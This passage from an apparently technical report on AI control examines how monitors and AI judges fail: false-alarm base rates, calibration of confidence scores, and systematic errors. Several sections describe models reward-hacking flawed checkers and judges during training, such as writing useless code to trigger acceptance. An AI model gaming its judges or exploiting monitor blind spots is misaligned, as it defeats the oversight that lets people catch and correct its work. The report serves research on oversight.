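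### When harmful actions are rare

Even a fairly accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose that an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and that the monitor has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It catches 90 of the harmful actions. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999 false alarms. The share of its flags that are right is:

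90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Catching more harmful actions would hardly change this figure. Even if a monitor caught all 100, only 1% of its flags would be right. For half of its flags to be right, the original monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.009%, or one false alarm for every 11,000 harmless actions.

The monitor in this example is still useful, because about one in 112 flagged actions is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 actions overall. But at five minutes each, the flagged actions would take about 840 hours to read, and the reader would still miss the 10 harmful actions that the monitor passed.

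The next table applies the same calculation to rates from the studies above. Rates measured on test cases may not hold for a real agent, and Anthropic's two rates come from different sets of actions, so the results are only a rough guide.

| Monitor | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
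| Claude Code's monitor | 17% | 0.4% | 83 | about 4,000 | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, verdict only | 15% | 36% | 85 | about 360,000 | 0.02% |

The three monitors catch nearly the same number of harmful actions, but one flags more than a third of everything the agent does. A test with equal numbers of good and bad outputs, such as *AutoMonitor-Bench*, makes this difference look much less important than it would be in deployment.

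How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. Claude Code usually responds to a blocked command by finding another way to do the job, so a false alarm typically leads to one extra attempt. If every flag goes to a person, false alarms can also make that person less attentive. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more harmless requests.

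### Reviewing code

Recent models miss very few bugs when the code is short and the requirements are clear. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six models as reviewers of short Python and Java programs. Most were small, inexpensive versions of current models, such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When asked only for a verdict, they missed about 1% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct.

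Many of those rejections were justified. Farrag looked for inputs that would make the rejected programs fail and, in all, found defects in 79 programs that had passed an earlier audit. With the labels corrected, the false alarm rate fell to 3.7%. That figure may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched mainly among programs the models had rejected and could have missed faulty ones they had accepted.

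The study repeated earlier work by Jin and Chen (2026). In their paper, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, models rejected an average of 41.9% of correct programs when asked for a verdict. Farrag's models rejected 14.9% when scored the same way. Both the models and the settings differed between the studies, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from better models. Faulty labels probably inflated the false alarm rate in both studies. For one group of programs, the original code for checking solutions never ran its tests. A developer who measures a monitor against labels like these could mistake its correct alarms for errors, and might then raise its alarm threshold.

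False alarms are also the main problem when models review hardware designs. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 circuit designs written in Verilog, each with a correct and a buggy version. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy versions, but false alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59%. GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the buggy versions but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. Models often rejected a correct design because they had misapplied a Verilog rule or added a requirement that was not in the specification.

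A model that rejects most designs will catch most bugs whether or not it understands them, so Mahmud checked the reasons given for each correct alarm. Together, the models identified the real defect in 94% of these alarms. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them. An editor that relied on its incorrect explanations would try to repair the wrong thing.

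Some of the errors occurred because the models, by default, had to give a verdict before their reasons. In 15 cases, a model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4, for instance, approved a circuit and then explained that it was buggy because it performed the wrong logical operation. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict raised the accuracy of three models by 11 to 16 percentage points, mostly by reducing false alarms.

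The choice of test bugs also affects a monitor's measured miss rate. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud compared real bugs, which other language models had made while writing the circuits, with artificial ones made by changing a single operator. The 12 reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. Developers often test monitors by planting bugs, and if those bugs are too simple, the monitor will look better than it is.

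### Errors made by editors

An editor can fail in more ways than a monitor because it changes the work. It may leave a fault in place, introduce a new one, or remove something useful.

Farrag also asked the six models to explain each rejection and propose a fix. When they correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the available tests. On the two most demanding sets of tests, the figure was 85.1%. When they wrongly rejected a correct program, 28.9% of their fixes failed the tests or did not run. That last figure comes from only 121 fixes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 44%.

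Asking for explanations and fixes also made the models slightly more likely to reject programs. On the corrected labels, they rejected 5.9% of correct programs, up from 3.7%, and still missed about 1% of buggy ones. The next table uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a company applied every proposed fix automatically.

| Per 100 programs | If 10 are buggy | If 1 is buggy |
|---|---|---|
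| Buggy programs that stay buggy | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Correct programs that the editor breaks | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Faulty programs afterwards | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The editor removes most of the faults when 10 programs in 100 are buggy, but when only 1 is, it leaves more faulty programs than it started with. At these rates, it breaks more programs than it fixes if fewer than about 1.8% are faulty at the start. A company could avoid much of the damage by running tests on each fix, since tests are how Farrag found the broken ones, but they would miss damage to behaviour they don't cover.

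Mistakes in longer tasks are harder to repair. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The agents detected 61% of their own incorrect solutions and repaired 49% of those, so they corrected only about 30% overall. Leniency towards their own work may have contributed to the missed errors, but it is a less likely explanation for the failed repairs, because by then the agents had recognised that something was wrong.

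Repairs can also break things that used to work. When Cuadron and Gupta told coding agents only that a check had failed, the agents repaired between a third and a half of their undetected errors, but they also broke existing features more often, by 3 to 9 percentage points. A false alarm can do even more damage if the editor accepts it. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the worst of 14 models damaged correct work in 60% of runs after a false accusation.

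Repeating the process does not reliably fix the problem. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o repeatedly revised initially secure programs to improve them. After five rounds, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the experiment used only ten programs.

The loss of useful material is harder to measure, because a test for faults may not detect missing content. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured it by asking models to make a change and then reverse it. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back. A perfect editor would reproduce the original ledger. After 20 edits of this kind, the three strongest models had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content.

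An editor in a control scheme might rewrite each output only once, so the results after a single edit and its reversal are more relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 19 models, preserved 96.8% of the content, while GPT-5 Mini preserved 86.3% and GPT-5 Nano only 30.3%. These models date from April 2026 or earlier, but the gap between strong and weak models matters for control because a trusted editor is usually a weak model.

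These studies measured ordinary faults that nobody had tried to hide from the editor. None of them tested whether an editor could remove a backdoor that another model had hidden.

### Good at one job, poor at the next

A monitor's results on one task are weak evidence of how well it will do on another, and a large gap between two monitors can nearly disappear when the task changes. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, with the verdict-only prompt, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of safety and permission violations and GPT-4o-mini missed 49%. On sycophancy and bias, DeepSeek-V3 missed 33% and GPT-4o-mini missed 29%.

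Bugs become much harder to find as the amount of code grows. The models in Farrag's study missed about 1% of faults in short programs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on proposed changes to real software projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, mentioned the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, so it missed 28.1%. Five months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had caught 47.7%.

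*SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma et al., 2026) gave agents whole codebases and asked them to find and fix every bug, with no hints. The best agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed only 4.7% of 4,068 known bugs. On a subset of the projects, it fixed 75.3% when it also had the original bug reports. Its main difficulty was therefore finding the bugs, which is also a monitor's job. An agent that fixes reported bugs well may be a poor choice for finding them.

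The ranking of models also changed between the two studies. Claude Opus 5 was the best at reviewing proposed changes in a comparison that included GPT-5.6 Sol, but it fixed only 1.3% of the bugs in *SWE-sweep*, while GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model, fixed 2.5%. The studies ran the models in different software and measured different things, so they don't show which model is better overall, but they suggest that a developer can't choose a monitor by taking the top model from the nearest ranking.

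Ability also varies within a single kind of task. The review agents were less effective on large changes and on bugs that could be understood only by reading other parts of the project. Even the best agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the change went into the project, but only 64.2% of those found afterwards. Bugs that people overlook may be harder for models too. The agents also sometimes relied on a misleading comment or description instead of checking what the code did.

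Performance fell by up to 25.5% on code from a large company's private projects, partly because more of those bugs depended on knowledge of the wider project. The private code also could not have been in the models' training data, whereas some of the public projects may have been. The researchers advise companies to build a test from past bugs in their own software. A test for a monitor would also need examples of the harmful actions the monitor is supposed to catch, and few companies will have many real ones.

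## Miscalibrated confidence scores

Many monitors give a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Developers can read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that an action is harmful only if the monitor is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A monitor can be good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones and still give badly calibrated scores.

### Measuring calibration

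Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain calibration with an example from the statistician A. P. Dawid. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. For a monitor, the condition is that for every score s:

P(harmful | score = s) = s

Suppose a monitor gives 1,000 actions a score of 0.9, and 600 of them are harmful. With perfect calibration, 900 would be harmful, so the score is too high by 0.3. The monitor gives another 9,000 actions a score of 0.1, and 450 of these, or 5%, are harmful.

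Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises such gaps in one number. Researchers sort the cases into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of harmful actions, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |average score in bin − share harmful in bin|

Here the ECE is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.075, where 0 would be perfect. The result can depend on how the scores are binned, because scores that are too high cancel out scores that are too low if they fall in the same bin.

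The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. For the 1,000 actions that scored 0.9, it is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. If the monitor had given them all 0.6, it would be 0.24. More generally, a group of actions with score s, of which a share r is harmful, has a Brier score of:

(s − r)² + r(1 − r)

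The first term is miscalibration, which developers can remove by changing the number. The second is the uncertainty that remains within the group, which they can reduce only with a monitor that can separate the harmful actions from the harmless ones. The table compares the monitor's scores with two alternatives for the same 10,000 actions.

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
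| 0.9 and 0.1, as the monitor gave them | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 and 0.05, the true rates | 0 | 0.067 | 0.76 |
| 0.105 for every action | 0 | 0.094 | 0.50 |

Assigning every action the overall rate of harm, 10.5%, gives a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but the scores don't help distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. This option has the worst Brier score, which is appropriate because the Brier score also penalizes failing to distinguish them.

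Studies of AI judges usually measure a judge's confidence that its verdict is correct, which is slightly different. If the monitor in the example flags everything above 0.5, it is 90% confident in all 10,000 verdicts and right about 9,150 of them. Measured this way, its ECE is only 0.015, even though 40% of its alarms are false. Developers should therefore check the calibration of alarms separately when harmful actions are rare.

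### When calibration matters

A team that reviews the 50 most suspicious actions each day only needs the monitor to rank actions in the right order. If the monitor halved all its scores, the same 50 would still be at the top. AUROC also depends only on the order, so a monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 could still be very poorly calibrated. Some papers don't separate calibration from ranking. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), for instance, uses "calibration" for whether a model's confidence ranks its right answers above its wrong ones.

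Calibration matters when someone relies on a score's exact value. A company might block every action that scores 0.8 or more, expecting at least 80% of the blocks to be justified. With the monitor above, only 60% would be. The company might also have based its threshold on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a harmful action is three times as bad as blocking a harmless one, and p is the probability of harm, blocking is worthwhile when 3p > 1 − p, or when p is above 25%. This calculation goes wrong if the scores are not real probabilities. One way to avoid the problem is to choose a threshold from measured miss and false alarm rates instead of treating the scores as probabilities.

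Risk estimates are harder to correct. The monitor's scores add up to an expected 1,800 harmful actions, but there were 1,050. An underestimate would be more dangerous. If the monitor had given each of the 9,000 less suspicious actions a score of 0.01, its developers would have expected 90 harmful actions among them, when there were 450. Calibration also matters when developers use confidence to decide what to send to a human, or when they average the scores of several models.

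### Three sources of confidence scores

The simplest way to get a score is to ask the monitor for one. Developers can also read the probabilities the monitor assigns to possible next words. If it must answer "safe" or "unsafe", they take the probabilities of those two words and rescale them to add up to 1. A third method is to run the monitor several times with some randomness and count the verdicts, so seven alarms in ten runs give a score of 0.7.

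*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared the three methods on 14 models, using JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one is correct and the other subtly wrong. The judge had to pick the better answer. For the agreement method, each judge answered ten times. The table gives results for three of the models, with ECE in percentage points.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, word probabilities | ECE, agreement |
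|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 | 45 | 47 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 27% | 57 | 66 | 67 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 74 | 65 | 69 |

No method was best for all three judges, and none came close to good calibration. Agreement across repeated verdicts is a poor measure of confidence when a judge makes the same mistake every time, because ten identical wrong verdicts count as complete confidence. The two weakest judges scored well below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing between two options, so something besides question difficulty probably contributed to their very large errors.

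Across the 14 models, all from 2025 or earlier, the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence ranged from about 12 points for Qwen3-235B-A22B, the most accurate model, to 74 for Mistral-Nemo. The least accurate judges tended to be the most overconfident, which is a problem for trusted monitors because they are usually the weaker models.

Other comparisons have reached conflicting conclusions about which method is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the best method can change with how researchers measure it, even when the answers are the same. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that one model can have well-calibrated word probabilities and poorly calibrated statements, or the reverse. A good result for one kind of score is therefore weak evidence of a good result for another.

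Small models are especially poor at stating their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters, when simply asked for their confidence as a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. These scores are also poor for ranking answers, because nearly all of them are tied. The spread of the model's word probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better.

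Developers can also combine two of the methods. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes averaging the digits a model might write after "0.", weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model is 60% likely to write 9 and 40% likely to write 7, and each digit stands for the middle of its range, the score is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87. This gives finer scores than using the single digit the model writes.

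The choice often depends on access and cost. Many companies that sell access to their models don't reveal word probabilities, and running a monitor ten times costs about ten times as much as running it once. Stated confidence is available from any model.

### Calibration depends on the cases

Guard models, which screen chat messages for harmful content, are the closest thing to a deployed monitor in this literature. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 datasets, measuring confidence by the probabilities each model gave to the words for each verdict. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for screening users' prompts and 11.4% for screening a chatbot's replies. Several models made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence.

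Calibration also varied with the chatbot that wrote the replies. One guard model, Llama-Guard2, had an ECE of 5.8% on replies from Qwen and 39.4% on replies from Zephyr. These are old models, but a company that replaces its untrusted model should probably measure its monitor's calibration again.

Newer models can be much better calibrated, at least when answering questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. A model that guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five of the 15 models scored worse than guessing at 25% would. Within each family, larger models did better than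 smaller ones of the same generation.

The paper treats a low Brier score as good calibration, but the score also rewards accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the two best scores despite being underconfident on all four types of question. In a monitor, underconfidence would also distort a risk estimate.

### Why language models are overconfident

Language models tend to be well calibrated after pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its penalty for each word depends on the probability it assigned to that word. If its probabilities were consistently too high or too low, a simple rescaling would reduce the penalty, so training would tend to make that correction. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

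Kalai and colleagues blame much of the later overconfidence on how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore averages 0.1 points by guessing and none by answering "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Since developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, they favour models that guess when unsure.

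Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if the probability of being correct, p, is greater than the confidence threshold, t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

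The argument concerns whether to answer at all, and a monitor that must return a score can't decline. But right-or-wrong grading doesn't reward accurate confidence scores either, because it penalizes a wrong verdict equally whether the model gave it with 99% confidence or 60%.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the remedy on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 4,326 factual questions. The models declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose. But when the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

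In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a reply to this work, Moon (2026) questions whether abstaining more often shows that a model is weighing its confidence. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, with three to eight billion parameters, and found that abstention depended much more on the prompt's wording than on the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

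Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that number with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. So a developer who tells a small monitor to raise an alarm only when it is "at least 90% sure" can't assume the figure will have any effect. It would be safer to collect the scores and apply the threshold in ordinary software.

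Two studies give more direct evidence that the later stages of training cause overconfidence. In Moon's study, the gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 9.3 percentage points larger after preference training than after the preceding fine-tuning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers makes models more overconfident. On mathematics problems, the models it tested had ECEs above 0.3.

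*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares three ways of training one small model on the same data. Fine-tuning on correct examples restored the model's calibration, but reinforcement learning and preference training did not. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy because the model got more answers right, but its confidence was no better matched to individual cases. The comparison is cleaner than Moon's, though it covers only one model.

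A model's calibration may also depend on whether it is assessing its own answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies overconfidence about a model's own answers as a basic cause of poor calibration. A monitor that gives a verdict and then rates its confidence in that verdict would be assessing its own answer, even if another model wrote the code under review.

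### Correcting scores with labelled data

Developers can often improve calibration without retraining the monitor. They collect cases with known outcomes, fit a formula that turns the monitor's scores into probabilities, and apply it to every new score.

Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

corrected score = σ(a × logit(s) + b)

Here logit(s) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), and σ converts log-odds back into a probability. In the earlier example, a = 0.76 and b = −1.27 turn scores of 0.9 and 0.1 into the true rates, 0.6 and 0.05.

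Temperature scaling is a simpler version that divides the log-odds by a single number and has no b. It pulls extreme scores towards 0.5, which helps with general overconfidence, but it can't correct a monitor that scores everything too high. A temperature that lowered 0.9 to 0.6 would also raise 0.1 to 0.4, much further from the true rate of 0.05.

Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting set of steps that never goes down as the score rises. If 40% of the actions scoring 0.7 were harmful but only 30% of those scoring 0.8, and the two groups were the same size, it would merge them and give both 35%. Because it doesn't assume any particular curve, it is more likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample.

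None of these methods makes a monitor better at finding harmful actions. A strictly increasing correction keeps scores in the same order and leaves equal scores equal. AUROC depends only on how bad outputs rank against good ones, so it cannot change. A team that reviews the 50 highest-scoring actions therefore gains nothing from such a correction. Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly because it merges groups of scores, which creates ties.

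A correction can also do harm if developers keep the old threshold. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, accepted an answer whenever the judge gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct. After Platt scaling with data from other tasks, the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average decision cost rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

### Corrections that stop working

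A correction fitted to one set of cases may be wrong for another, even if the monitor has not changed. In the earlier example, 10.5% of actions were harmful, and a corrected score of 0.6 was accurate. The monitor gave its high score to 57% of harmful actions and 4.5% of harmless ones. Now suppose it scores 100,000 actions, only 100 of them harmful. At the same rates, it will give the high score to about 57 harmful actions and 4,465 harmless ones. The corrected score is still 0.6, but the true chance of harm is about 1.3%.

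If only the rate of harm has changed, developers who know the new rate can adjust for it. In practice, the kinds of action will often have changed too. Afrin and Shihab tested how well corrections transfer between tasks, using eight small open judges and eight tasks, including mathematics, programming and summarising. They fitted each correction on 24 labelled answers from one task and applied it to another, giving 448 combinations of a judge and two tasks. The table shows the average change in Brier score, where a negative number is an improvement, and how often the correction made the score worse.

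| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted on another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on another task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 cases from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Temperature scaling probably transferred better because, unlike the other two methods, it can learn little about how common right answers were in the original task. A method that used unlabelled scores to estimate how common right answers were in the new task made things worse in 49% of cases.

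The improvements are less impressive than they look because the judges' original scores were so poor. Their average Brier score was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by assigning 0.5 to every answer. The best correction lowered the average to about 0.243, so it may have done little more than pull overconfident scores towards the middle. With only 40 answers per task, the results for individual judges are also very noisy.

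Platt scaling fitted on another task did more harm to better judges. It worsened the Brier score in 55% of cases for four more capable open models, and by an average of 0.052 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fitting it on 16 labelled cases from the new task instead improved Sonnet 4.5's score by the same amount.

Developers need some labels from the new setting to calibrate confidence scores there, unless they make assumptions about how the cases have changed. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two hypothetical settings that look identical without labels, although 25% of the answers are right in one and 75% in the other. A method without labels will give the same probability in both, so it must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of them.

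Those labels are hard to get for a monitor. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 16 actions will almost certainly contain no harmful ones, and developers would have to label about 160,000 actions to find 16 harmful ones. They could plant harmful actions instead, but they would then have to assume that the monitor scores planted actions the same way as real ones.

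## Why systematic errors are worse than random ones

A monitor's average miss rate, like its calibration, depends on the cases in the test. Suppose that two monitors each miss 5% of the bad outputs in a test. One of them, the "even" monitor, misses 5% of every kind of bad output. The other, the "patchy" monitor, catches everything in 95% of cases and misses everything in the remaining 5%, which all happen to be faults in code that handles dates. In general:

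average miss rate = Σ (share of bad outputs of each kind × miss rate for that kind)

The table shows what happens to the average as date faults become rarer or more common.

| Date faults as a share of bad outputs | Even monitor misses | Patchy monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 5% (the test) | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 20% |
| 50% | 5% | 50% |

If the company starts work on a calendar app and date faults rise to half of all bad outputs, the patchy monitor will miss that half, even though the monitor has not changed. Real monitors tend to be patchy, as their uneven results on *AutoMonitor-Bench* showed.

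The two monitors also differ when an agent repeats a mistake. If the agent makes the same date error in three files, the patchy monitor is certain to miss all three, while the even monitor has a 1 in 8,000 chance of doing so, assuming its errors are independent.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the output is right or wrong, and as systematic if its probability depends on something else about the task or the output, such as its format. Unlike the rate of random errors, the rate of systematic errors can change as the model's outputs change, even if the same share of them is correct.

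### Selection by a flawed judge

Cases can shift towards a monitor's weak area without anyone intending it. Keeping the outputs that the monitor approves and discarding the rest is enough to cause this. A company might do so by training an agent on work the monitor has approved, or by letting the agent revise a piece of code until it passes.

Suppose an agent attempts a hard task 1,000 times and produces 100 good outputs and 900 bad ones. Neither monitor raises false alarms, so each approves all 100 good outputs, along with 45 of the bad ones. The company then trains the agent to produce good and bad outputs in the same proportions as the approved set, and repeats the process.

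| Round | Even monitor's miss rate | Bad share of what it approves | Patchy monitor's miss rate | Bad share of what it approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 31% | 5% | 31% |
| 2 | 5% | 2% | 100% | 31% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.1% | 100% | 31% |

The even monitor's mistakes don't last long, because a bad output that passes by luck will probably fail the next check. With the patchy monitor, date faults are the only bad outputs left after the first round, and it misses every one. If date faults were easier to produce than good work, training might even make them more common, which could make the outcome worse still.

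The UK AISI paper *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that do safety research. It argues that training these agents for human approval will concentrate their mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agents are not scheming.

### Choosing the best of n answers

In best-of-n, the simplest form of selection, a model writes n answers to the same question, a judge scores them, and the developers keep the highest-scoring one. A larger n makes the set more likely to contain an excellent answer, but also more likely to contain one the judge badly overrates.

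Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this trade-off with models from the GPT-3 era. Human ratings were too expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true quality of each answer and trained smaller models to imitate it. The smaller models then acted as judges. As n grew, the judges' scores for the chosen answers kept rising, but the true scores rose and then fell. The true score R, measured as the gain over an ordinary answer, followed the curve:

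R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. The constant α reflects the initial benefit of selection, and β reflects how quickly the judge's errors reduce that benefit. The true score peaks when d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it would peak at 1.0 when n is about 150, then fall to 0.66 by n = 60,000. Larger judges had smaller values of β, so selection could go further before the true score began to fall.

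Random errors alone would not produce this fall. Suppose that a judge's score is the true score plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. Then:

expected true gain = gain in judge's score × Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, each extra point in the judge's score still means half a point of real improvement. The scores overstate the benefit of selection, but more selection never makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the judge may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

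A newer experiment shows that selection can achieve little when the judge is weak. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judge them without seeing the tests. Choosing the judge's favourite of the 16 instead of a single program raised the judge's pass rate from about 47% to about 88%, but the share that passed the real tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

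### Training against a judge

Reinforcement learning applies selection repeatedly. To study its effects, Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker for arithmetic answers and used it to train small models. Random errors mostly slowed learning. But when the checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, its miss rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 of 500, and the model stopped improving. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write useless code instead of doing the sum, so its accuracy fell almost to zero.

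The checker's initial miss rate did not predict how much it harmed training. In one variation, the checker accepted near misses only on one side of the right answer. It made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse. Systematic false alarms did less harm. A checker that rejected every answer in English delayed learning, but one model recovered by answering in Chinese.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, also concludes that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one study it cites, a model whose rewards were reversed on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so random errors are not always harmless. Systematic errors that a model could not learn to trigger had much the same effect as random ones. The evidence is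 narrow because most of the tasks were mathematical and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

AI judges can deteriorate in the same way as the checkers with planted errors. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* reports experiments in which small models learned to solve math problems, with a judge's approval as their only reward. The judges did not change during training. The table shows results for the smallest model, which started at 33% accuracy.

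| Judge | Miss rate before training | Miss rate late in training | Model's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% | 9% |

The best judge degraded less than the others, but its miss rate still nearly tripled. It also failed to improve the model's accuracy, but this is weaker evidence against the judge, because the model did not clearly improve even when the researchers rewarded it for correct answers.

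Larger models show a similar pattern. In a Google DeepMind study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash against a weaker judge, Flash Lite. The model's reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall, and a still weaker judge failed sooner. This suggests that weak trusted monitors may fail in a similar way.

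Adding a critic that argued against each solution worked better. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. But the critic needed a word limit, because in early trials without one it won almost every argument, whether or not the solution was correct.

A judge with a low miss rate before training can still end with a high one. Zhou trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, using each model's approval of its own answers as the reward. The judge with the lowest initial miss rate, 44%, ended with the highest, 93%. The other two started at 60% and 65% and both ended at 89%. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) also found that judges with similar accuracy before training diverged during training, and that the more capable ones held up better.

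Zhou's training runs mostly used models that had to answer without reasoning at length, which kept their accuracy low. The gap between a judge's pass rate and the true pass rate cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so the largest possible gap is smaller for a more accurate model. In two of five runs with a Gemma model, the judge's pass rate did not rise.

Developers can sometimes correct a systematic error once they know its cause. Zhou's judges were too easily swayed by the answer they were evaluating. When one judge had to write its own answer first, its miss rate was 1%, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the solution. But on programming problems, the same change made the smallest judge slightly worse because most of its own solutions were wrong.

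### Why loyalty does not help

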